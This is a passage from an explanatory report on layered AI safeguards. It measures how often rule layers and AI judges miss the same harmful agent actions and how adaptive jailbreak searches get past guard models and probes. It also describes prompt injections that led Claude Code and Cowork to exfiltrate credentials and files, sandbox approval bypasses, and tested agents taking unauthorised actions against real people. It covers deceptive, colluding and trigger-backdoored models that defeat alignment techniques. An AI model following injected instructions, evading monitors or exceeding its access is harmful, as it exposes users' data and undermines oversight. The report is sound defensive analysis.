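The formulas in the previous section need a correlation or a joint miss rate, and testing each layer separately doesn't provide either. Before measuring them, an assessor has to decide what counts as failing together. Suppose an attacker can get another customer's balance past the bank's rule with one message and past its classifier with a different one. Both layers have failed to prevent the same harm, but on different messages, so a system that uses both layers might stop both messages.

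### Three questions and three tests

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three questions that people often treat as one. Each needs its own test.

| Question | Test | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker cause the same harms past each layer? | Separate-attack test | Attacks each layer alone, adapting to that layer, and compares the lists of harms that got through |
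| Do the layers miss the same inputs? | Same-input test | Gives every layer identical inputs and counts the ones that all of them miss |
| What gets through the whole system? | Assembled test | Attacks all the layers working together |

The correlation formula describes two layers given the same input, so it applies to the same-input test. A separate-attack test can give a very different result. If an attacker can find, for every customer's balance, one message that defeats the bank's rule and another that defeats its classifier, but the other layer would always catch each message, the separate-attack test shows complete overlap and the same-input test shows none.

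Neither result determines what the assembled system will let through, because one layer can change what the next one receives. *The Price of Safety* (2026) gives an example from a test of four defences for the stored memory that an AI agent consults. When the researchers stacked all four, the component that ranks the retrieved memories lost access to the store and failed on every question. They noticed the fault because the program crashed, and they fixed it before the main runs. They point out that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result.

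### Rules and AI judges given the same actions

Yang ran a same-input test on five safeguards for AI agents, using 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands. People had labelled 560 of these as actions to block. The first safeguard, which Yang calls the rule layer, is a program that compares the text of an action with 174 patterns. Unlike a rule in a prompt, it does not depend on a model following instructions. The other four are AI judges, which are language models that read the action and return a verdict. They are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

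The main results come from two pairs of layers with similar miss rates.

| Pair | Misses by each layer alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Two judges had almost five times as many joint misses as the product rule predicts, while the rule layer and a judge had close to the predicted number. The same pattern held for the other pairs. By the previous section's count of multiplication-equivalent layers, any two judges equalled about 1.2 to 1.4 layers when Yang counted referrals to a human as misses. The rule layer and a judge equalled about 1.9 to 2.1.

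Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 431 of the harmful actions, and its misses were correlated with those of all four other judges. Together, the OpenAI and DeepSeek judges were equivalent to about 1.26 independent layers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found similar overlap on a different labelling task, where a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

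Yang also measured what each layer adds to three existing judges. The totals cover all four possible trios and again count referrals as misses. The rule layer caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, and a fourth judge caught 22. But lowering a layer's own miss rate doesn't necessarily improve the system. An extra set of patterns for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, yet it caught no actions that any trio of judges had missed.

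#### Referrals to a human

The judges and the rule layer could also refer an action to a person instead of deciding. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other judges each referred between 2 and 17. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of harmful actions and was easily the best judge. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, about as many as the other judges. Adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges caught either 21 or 13 more actions, depending on how referrals are counted. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the counting method, each time in favour of the judge that referred most.

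Whether a referral should count as a catch or a miss depends on whether somebody reviews it and how well. The table above counts every referral as a catch, which is optimistic because Yang had no data on human reviewers and the testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Counting referrals as misses raises the two judges' joint miss rate to 6.3% and leaves that of the rule layer and Claude Opus at 1.3%.

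#### Unfamiliar cases

The rule layer had an advantage on most of the actions because its developers had tuned it on 300 of them and written another 630, adding a pattern whenever one of the 630 exposed a gap. It missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each set. On 189 actions from areas its standard patterns did not cover, including cloud accounts and software build systems, it missed 46 of the 87 harmful ones (52.9%).

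Each judge caught all but one to three of those 46, counting referrals as catches. The combination did well, but mostly because of the judges. A layer that misses half of all harmful actions can catch only about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

The layers' misses were also less independent when Yang compared the layers on 558 risky shell commands from another research team's collection, counting referrals as misses. The rule layer missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The overlap between the rule layer's misses and a judge's was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The 1.3% joint miss rate therefore depends on the mix of actions in the test and can't be assumed to hold for a company whose agents do different work.

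#### No correlation found, but independence not established

A correlation near zero in a sample of 560 could be due to chance. Yang therefore tried to show that the rule layer's misses were independent of each judge's, using a limit set before collecting most of the new verdicts. Yang used the odds ratio, which divides the odds that a judge misses an action the rule layer missed by the odds that the judge misses one the rule layer caught. A ratio of 1 means no association, and Yang required good evidence that the true ratio was between 0.5 and 2.

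None of the four pairs met the requirement. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with any ratio from 0.31 to 10. Three of the pairs had so few joint misses that they could not have passed even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. All four passed a looser test, which required only a correlation below 0.3. But a pair of judges that clearly failed together also passed, so Yang rejected this test as evidence of independence.

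An assessor with data like these can still report the joint miss rate and its uncertainty. For seven joint misses in 560 actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice what the product rule predicts. That range is more useful than a statement that the layers are independent, and the assessor can check it against the harm the company is willing to accept.

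#### A model nobody had asked for

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model answered each call. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar set but only 32% of those in the tuning set, so a comparison between the sets would partly have reflected differences between the two models.

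Yang had planned to use only the version that answered most often. That would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also reported the versions separately. The rule layer's misses showed little correlation with the misses of either version.

The model version can greatly affect a single layer's score. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the harmful actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later collection. The way the model was asked also mattered. Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and on six in another. The contrast between pairs of judges and mixed pairs was much more stable across these changes than the individual miss rates were.

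The information shown to the judges may also distort a test. Each action came with a human-written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the answer. Yang hid the descriptions from the judges for the main results. When the DeepSeek judge could see them, its misses in the unfamiliar set fell from five to none.

The largest limitation is that nobody adapted the actions to the safeguards. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them, which leaves only the judge as a safeguard.

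### How much overlap an attack produces by itself

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers. They protected two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, with seven safeguards:

- a filter for improbable wording
- a filter for unusual fragments of text
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify requests and replies
- a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity at an early stage of processing
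- a similar probe at a middle stage
- an added prompt that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests
- a program that gives the model several slightly altered copies of a request and follows the majority of its responses

For the separate-attack test, an automated search tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests past each safeguard in turn. The researchers repeated this three times from different random starting points. On Vicuna, the correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Taken alone, those figures suggest that very different safeguards have the same weaknesses.

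The researchers then compared repeated runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above this baseline, a small difference given that the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. The attack succeeds on many of the same requests each time, with or without safeguards, so the test gave no evidence that any particular pair shared a weakness.

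Much of the overlap came from differences in difficulty between requests, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. Vicuna readily gives harmful answers to some requests and seldom does to others. When the researchers adjusted for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The product rule still fails for these layers, whatever the cause of the overlap. But if the layers fail together because Vicuna readily answers certain requests, replacing one filter with another of a different design may not help much.

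On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34% of the overlap. The baseline was also much less certain, with estimates of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests. After two runs, no pair of safeguards exceeded the baseline, but the third run lowered the average estimate enough that eight pairs did. A single comparison between two runs is therefore a poor basis for a baseline, especially when attacks rarely succeed.

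Yang's results leave the cause of the overlap between judges equally uncertain. Case difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how Yang measured it and whether referrals counted as catches. Neither study shows how much of the overlap would remain if all cases were equally hard.

The guard model let through only about 3% of the attacks on Vicuna, so there were hardly any misses to compare with those of the other safeguards. Its correlation with each of them was at most 0.11, but this is weak evidence that it would be the ideal partner. Correlation is least informative about the strongest safeguards, which are the ones a developer most wants to assess.

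Deciding which attacks had succeeded was difficult because the AI grader declined to judge 240 of the 8,003 replies. Most of those 240 replies were to successful attacks, and a second grader found 167 of them harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

### Layers that agree because they do nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. On Vicuna, neither the filter for improbable wording nor the early probe blocked a single prompt, so both passed on the model's own answers. This gave them a correlation of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness but here came from the model's answers alone.

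The wording filter blocked every prompt in a different, cruder attack, but none of the fluent prompts used here. To identify such cases, the researchers also recorded how the unprotected model answered the same 800 prompts. If the results with a safeguard match the unprotected model's, the safeguard made no difference to those attacks.

This comparison can also expose a safeguard that blocks many prompts but prevents little harm. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, or 64%, but its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with the unprotected model's because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The filter for unusual text blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation was 0.52 because it stopped many that would have worked. An assessor should therefore calculate miss rates from inputs that cause harm when the safeguard is absent.

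The researchers ran this test only once on each model, so they had no repeated runs with which to measure its uncertainty.

### Attacking the assembled system

Testing the whole system would be unnecessary if tests of each safeguard alone predicted the result. To check whether they do, Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the requests on which every safeguard had failed when attacked alone, then attacked the whole system directly.

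| System | Predicted from separate attacks | Assembled system | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama-2, six without the guard model | 1% | 6% | 5% |

With the guard model in place, too few attacks succeeded for a meaningful comparison. Without it, more attacks got through than predicted on both models. The 47% prediction was much better than the product rule's, which multiplies the six safeguards' separate rates to get about 14%. A developer who assumed independence would expect a quarter of the successful attacks that occurred.

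The researchers also assembled four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna. None of the pairs let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation between runs of the attack could explain much of it. With no safeguards, the search succeeded on 74% of requests. The correlation between runs was 0.62, which implies that two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Requiring success in two separate runs therefore lowers the rate by 7 points even when there is nothing to bypass. The gaps for the four pairs were about that size, at 7 to 9 points, and requiring success in six runs would lower the rate further. Testing the safeguards separately gave too optimistic a figure in either case, but this comparison is weak evidence that they interfered with one another.

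An earlier version of the study found the opposite. The results of attacking each safeguard separately implied that 19% of attacks would get past all six, but none did, because the search could not find a prompt that satisfied all six at once. The revised study differs in several ways, including how the researchers set the filters. They had originally used the same harmless requests to set the filters and to measure false alarms. Using outside examples instead raised the share of attacks that got past one filter from 35% to 64%. The reversal shows why researchers who test safeguards together and find no bypass need to describe how they searched as well as the result.

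False alarms are better evidence that the safeguards interact. The researchers gave the system 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. When they tested the seven safeguards separately, 60 of the requests led to a refusal from at least one. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that every safeguard had let through on its own. Luck in an attack cannot explain the difference, because there was no attack and all three runs gave the same result.

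The likely reason is that two of the safeguards change what the model receives. One adds a prompt that encourages refusal, and the other replaces the request with altered copies. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The full system refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests. Adding up each layer's false alarms would have missed this effect, so the bank would need to test its whole system on ordinary customers' questions before release.

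*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that developers must test layered systems as a whole, against attackers who understand how the systems are built.

### Changing the attacker

The guard model let through 3% of the automated search's attacks on Vicuna, which made it by far the strongest safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the separate attacks using another language model as the attacker. The automated search had tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the attacker model tried 24. The table shows how often each succeeded.

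| Safeguard | Automated search (720 candidates) | Attacker model (24 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 72% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Filter for unusual text | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |

The prompt encouraging refusal moves from joint last to first in the ranking, and the guard model falls from first to about level with the altered copies. The guard is also much less effective against the attacker model than the 19% alone suggests, because that attacker succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguards.

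The result for the guard model holds despite the unequal budgets. The attacker model did better against the guard with a thirtieth of the candidates, so the kind of attack must have made the difference. The 3% miss rate was accurate for the automated search, but it is badly misleading as a general measure of the guard's strength.

The budgets do matter for the other six safeguards, against which the attacker model succeeded less often. It may be a weaker attacker, or it may have had too few tries. The refusal prompt's first place is a fair comparison with the other safeguards under the same small budget, but the prompt might not stay first if the attacker model had 720 candidates. A test with equal budgets would be needed to find out whether the prompt is effective against this kind of attacker or only against brief attempts. The prompt also has a major drawback, because with no other safeguard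 in place, it raised the number of harmless requests the model refused from eight to 39 out of 100.

With both attackers, however, no pair of safeguards clearly overlapped more than two runs against the unprotected model did. This finding therefore doesn't depend on a single method of attack, although it comes from two old models and one set of requests.

### When no test is possible

Some layers are meant to prevent failures in AI systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can run any of the three tests on them. An assessor can still ask which conditions would defeat each layer and whether the lists overlap. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai do this for seven techniques intended to make an AI system behave as its developers want:

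- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI rates the answers according to written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty and alter it to steer the model.
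- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined work.

They then compare these techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. The next table rearranges their results by condition.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
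|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
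| Narrow training on bad behaviour, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

The clearest overlap is among the three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods, which are human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. Every condition that defeats human feedback would also defeat the other two, both of which have only one further weakness, collusion between AIs. A developer that uses all three should therefore be cautious about counting them as three layers. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which several standard training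 methods, including human feedback, together failed to remove a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger.

The paper's recommendations are less reliable, partly because it contradicts itself. The detailed analysis and the table list dangerous generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering, because altering a model's internal activity during training might teach it to deceive more effectively. The later discussion says the technique is weak against only one of the seven failures, early deception. It then recommends combining representation engineering with debate, on the ground that the pair would prevent almost all the failures. Only the detailed analysis gives a reason for its view, so it is safer to assume that dangerous generalisation could defeat both techniques.

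Even without that contradiction, checking one condition at a time makes the pair look stronger than it is. Debate is supposed to catch deceptive models, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering is unaffected by collusion, but it can fail if a model has learned to deceive. Each condition alone appears to leave one technique working, but both can fail if deceptive models collude. The pair also loses its protection against early deception if developers leave debate out because they find it too expensive.

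The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification. In the detailed analysis, Dung and Mai write that AIs trained this way may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they classify them as prone to neither. They recommend the technique along with Scientist AI because, they say, these two have the fewest weaknesses. Iterated amplification has two weaknesses in the table, the same number as representation engineering, and four in the detailed analysis.

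Counting weaknesses would be a doubtful way to choose even if the counts were consistent, because the conditions aren't equally likely and one severe weakness can matter more than three mild ones. Two techniques may also be vulnerable to the same condition to very different degrees. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and their list of conditions incomplete. A shared entry in the table is a good reason to doubt that two techniques would fail independently, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that they would, because a condition missing from the list could defeat both.

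## Deciding whether safeguards can be ranked

The guard model in the previous section let through 3% of one attacker's attempts and 19% of another's, so it lost first place among the safeguards. Workplace safety specialists and AI developers nevertheless publish orders of preference among safeguards, with reasons. An assessor using such an order needs to know what it ranks safeguards by, because the safeguard that prevents the most harm may not be the most reliable or the hardest to bypass.

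### Orders that people already use

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a training page from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, lists five ways to protect workers from a hazard, from most to least effective. For a workshop that cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent, they might be:

- elimination, such as buying parts that need no cleaning
- substitution, such as changing to a milder solvent
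- engineering controls, such as a hood that draws the vapour away
- administrative controls, such as shorter shifts at the cleaning bench
- personal protective equipment, such as respirators

The order reflects how much each control depends on people. NIOSH's infographic *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016) says the top three are more effective because they work "without significant human interaction". A hood protects even a tired worker, but a respirator protects only someone who wears it properly. The infographic adds that the two lower levels can also be effective. An older NIOSH page with the same title says elimination and substitution tend to be the hardest to introduce into an existing process, but may be cheap at the design stage. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* is more cautious about the order, describing the list as starting with the controls "perceived to be most effective".

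The hierarchy of controls ranks protections against hazards such as solvent vapour, which do not try to get around them, so it is a poor guide to how hard a safeguard is to bypass. The ranking also holds only if each control does what its name suggests. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the hacking tasks in Moonshot's test even though hacking material had been removed from its training data, a safeguard that looks like elimination, the top of the hierarchy.

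AI developers also prefer limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* advises designers to start with containment, limiting what an agent can reach, and only then to steer the model's behaviour. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) uses "Layer 1" for policies that ordinary software enforces and "Layer 2" for defences that use AI models to judge risk. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* reports that Google has since advised moving security boundaries out of the model and into the infrastructure around it.

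| Order | What it ranks | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| NIOSH's hierarchy | Effectiveness at reducing workers' exposure | Upper levels depend less on what people do |
| Anthropic's guidance | Reliability, as a guide to what to design first | The company's own incidents and miss rates |
| Google's two layers | Predictability | How the two kinds of software work |

None of the three sources ranks safeguards by how hard they are to bypass. Díaz and colleagues do credit Layer 2 with significantly raising the difficulty and cost of an attack, and they also say that neither layer is enough alone.

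### The case for limits in code

The best evidence for Anthropic's order is an exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher e-mailed an employee asking for help with a task and attached a ready-made prompt. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a safeguard that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network and file access would have helped, because they block the upload whatever the reason for it.

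Repeated attempts are also more likely to overcome a model's resistance. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. A permission check returns the same result for the same request, so an agent can't get past it by rewording its reasons. Lecture slides from UT Austin note that the operating system enforces such a boundary, so it doesn't depend on good intentions.

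People can also inspect a limit in code. Díaz and colleagues describe an example policy that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. A tester can try $99, $100, $500 and $501 and learn almost everything about how the policy treats a single purchase. No short list of test cases reveals as much about a classifier that reads free text. For some designs, engineers can also prove that a limit holds under stated assumptions, as with CaMeL's guarantee that planted text can't add a step to an agent's plan.

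A designer can even leave out any way to make an exception. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. The user's credentials stayed outside it, and no program had the authority to let a command out. An attacker with complete control of the model would still have found no credentials to steal. Anthropic later moved the part of the agent that talks to the user outside the virtual machine, because the whole product had been unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. The code the agent writes still runs inside.

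### Where limits in code fail

Cowork's network filter permitted connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a file planted in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was a permitted address. Anthropic now assumes that permitting an address permits everything anyone can do there, and it has added a check that rejects keys from outside the session.

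The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, inside virtual machines that isolated them from its other systems. It deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could work as a capable human attacker would. Some agents then took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Stolen credentials let an attacker get past a permission without breaking it, because software that checks a password or access key cannot detect whether the credential's owner is the one using it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

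Other permissions are only as strong as the judgment of the person who grants exceptions. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command. A persuasive planted prompt, or a tired user who clicks to approve, can lead that program to run a command without it. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which leaves people with fewer decisions to make. But an assessor who rates the sandbox as hard to bypass has to include the approval step in the rating.

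The software that enforces a limit can have flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the project. Just opening a stranger's project could therefore run the stranger's code. The established sandbox software underneath Anthropic's products kept working, and the parts that failed were ones the company had written itself.

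Some harms require no forbidden action. An agent that sends ten orders of $99 spends $990 without triggering Google's example policy, unless the policy also tracks total spending. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an e-mail after reading a document may be what the user wants or may be a leak, and a simple policy can't distinguish the two. When the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a poison, permissions on tools and data don't block it.

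A strong limit may also weaken another layer. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their monitoring software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic provides event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but acknowledges that the logs do not provide live monitoring.

### Four safeguards against four attackers

These failures affect some attackers' chances of success much more than others'. The next table covers one harm, the bank's assistant disclosing another customer's account details, with each safeguard acting alone. The trained refusal is the model's learned tendency not to reveal private data, and the permission restricts database queries to the logged-in customer's records.

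All the attackers except the administrator have an ordinary customer login. The administrator can edit the assistant's prompt, classifier settings and permissions, but can't access the database directly. An attacker who could read the database directly would not need the assistant. The last attacker is an expert who also has a copy of the model's weights.

| Safeguard | Novice with an evening | Expert with a week | Administrator | Expert with the weights |
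|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule | Minutes (reasoned) | Minutes (reasoned) | Minutes, by editing it (reasoned) | Minutes (reasoned) |
| Trained refusal | An hour or more (reasoned) | 5–6% of attacks work within 100 attempts (measured, other harms) | An hour or more, because it has no off switch (reasoned) | Hours, after private practice (reasoned) |
| Output classifier | Longer than an evening (reasoned) | About 30 hours for the one serious bypass found (measured, weapons advice) | Minutes, by switching it off (reasoned) | Days, because the copy offers no practice against it (reasoned) |
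| Permission | No way through (reasoned) | No way through without a software flaw or stolen login (reasoned) | Minutes, by widening it (reasoned) | No way through without a software flaw or stolen login (reasoned) |

Fourteen of the 16 entries are based on reasoning rather than measurement. The two measured entries come from other systems and other harms, and they can't be compared with each other because one is a success rate and the other is a time. The phishing exercise suggests that even the measured entry for trained refusal may be optimistic, since a single well-written prompt succeeded 24 times in 25 when it reached the model through a trusted user.

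For the three attackers who are customers, the permission is the hardest safeguard to bypass, followed by the classifier, the refusal and the rule. For the administrator, the trained refusal is the hardest, because the administrator can change the other three from a settings page but still has to get the model to comply. Even so, the refusal may offer little protection, since rewriting the prompt to present the user as bank staff might be enough to bypass it. An administrator who can also replace the model can bypass all four in minutes.

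If someone published a bypass, the first column would change. A novice with the expert's method would find the classifier easier to bypass than the refusal until the bank updated the classifier.

The order changes again if the harm is detailed advice on making a chemical weapon. The permission no longer matters, because the advice requires no customer records. If an attacker has the model's weights, the trained refusal is the only one of the four safeguards left, and further training can remove it. Filtering the original training data might still slow this attacker. UK AISI tested that approach on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training.

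### What a ranking for one attacker requires

A comparison of two safeguards needs the same harm, attacker and budget for both, and exact versions of each. It also needs more than one number per safeguard, because the effort required varies between attackers of similar skill and between attempts by the same attacker. Let F(t) be the probability that an attacker of the stated kind gets past a safeguard with effort t or less. Safeguard A is harder to bypass than safeguard B, up to a budget of b, if:

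F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t) for every t up to b, and F_A(t) < F_B(t) for at least one such t

Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It is a strict requirement, and safeguards that fail in different ways often don't meet it. Suppose one company in ten has misconfigured its permission in a way an expert finds within an hour, and nearly all the other permissions hold for a week. A classifier rarely fails in the first hour but fails under persistent work.

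| Expert's budget | Permission bypassed | Classifier bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10% | 1% |
| One day | 10% | 15% |
| One week | 12% | 70% |

With these illustrative figures, the classifier is harder to bypass than the permission for an expert with an hour, but the permission is harder for an expert with a day or a week. Averaging over both cases would hide this change in ranking. A company can often find out which case applies by checking its own configuration, which takes much less work than a week of attacks.

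The difference also has to be larger than the uncertainty in the measurements. If 12 of 20 experts get past one classifier within a week and eight of 20 similar experts get past another, the second looks better by 20 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points in the first classifier's favour to 50 points in the second's. With 100 experts for each classifier and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 34 points in the second's favour, which would give the ranking some support. Few developers can recruit 200 experts, so many comparisons will not support a ranking.

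A test in which nobody succeeds can't rank two safeguards either, because it gives only a lower limit for each.

### Why some pairs have no order

One safeguard is harder to bypass than another in general only if it is at least as hard for every relevant attacker and harder for at least one. This condition, called dominance, gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of safeguards but not others. Similarly, a pupil who scores higher than another in every subject ranks ahead, but if each leads in a different subject, they can't be ranked until somebody decides how much each subject counts.

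Four of the six pairs in the bank's table can be ranked. The permission dominates the classifier and the rule because it is just as hard for the administrator to bypass and harder for everyone else. The classifier and the trained refusal also dominate the rule. But the refusal can't be ranked against the permission or the classifier, because it is harder for the administrator to bypass and easier for the customers.

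Taking the administrator off the list would produce a complete order with the permission on top. Leaving administrators out may be reasonable if, for example, every change to the assistant's settings needs a second person's approval, but it would be a mistake to do so only because they prevent a complete order. The bank should therefore choose its list of attackers before it sees any results.

The bank could also force a complete ranking by weighting the attackers. It could estimate that 95% of attempts will come from customers and 5% from staff, then compare the safeguards by the expected number of disclosures. That is a legitimate basis for spending money, but it doesn't rank the safeguards by how hard they are to bypass. A safeguard can allow fewer expected disclosures than another and still be trivial to bypass for the attacker who could do the most damage.

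Even a clear result for the bank's permission would not apply to all permissions. Safeguards of the same type vary in strength, and the weakest permission can be easier to bypass than a good classifier. According to Anthropic, a sandbox needs limits on both files and network connections, but one with only one of these limits is still called a sandbox. If it limits only files, a compromised agent can send out sensitive ones over the network. If it limits only network connections, the agent can alter the system to gain network access. Similarly, Yang's rule layer missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in unfamiliar areas, and the AI judges caught nearly all of those.

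To compare categories of safeguards, someone would have to sample from each, for instance by testing the permissions and classifiers of 50 companies against the same attackers. The result would describe typical safeguards, and a company would still have to find out whether its own were typical.

### How the difficulty can change within months

A ranking is also specific to the time it was made. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberate weaknesses.

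GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time and cost of a typical success:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
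|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded in all 12 runs. It might still fail sometimes, but 12 straight successes would be unlikely if its success rate were below about 74%. The "five hours" in Constantin's title refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

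The test conditions limit how far the results apply to a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models ran with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results do not describe what the public can do with them. The network had automated defences but no staff watching for intruders and responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold, although the models had no login credentials or internet access. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

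The institute nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes the test may be able to do more. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures occurred within a fixed budget, and Thesis9 adds that it might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts.

Earlier tests make the change look just as fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a smaller, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps. UK AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts at the task, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from the two networks. The comparison between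 the three OpenAI models is firmer because they attacked the same network.

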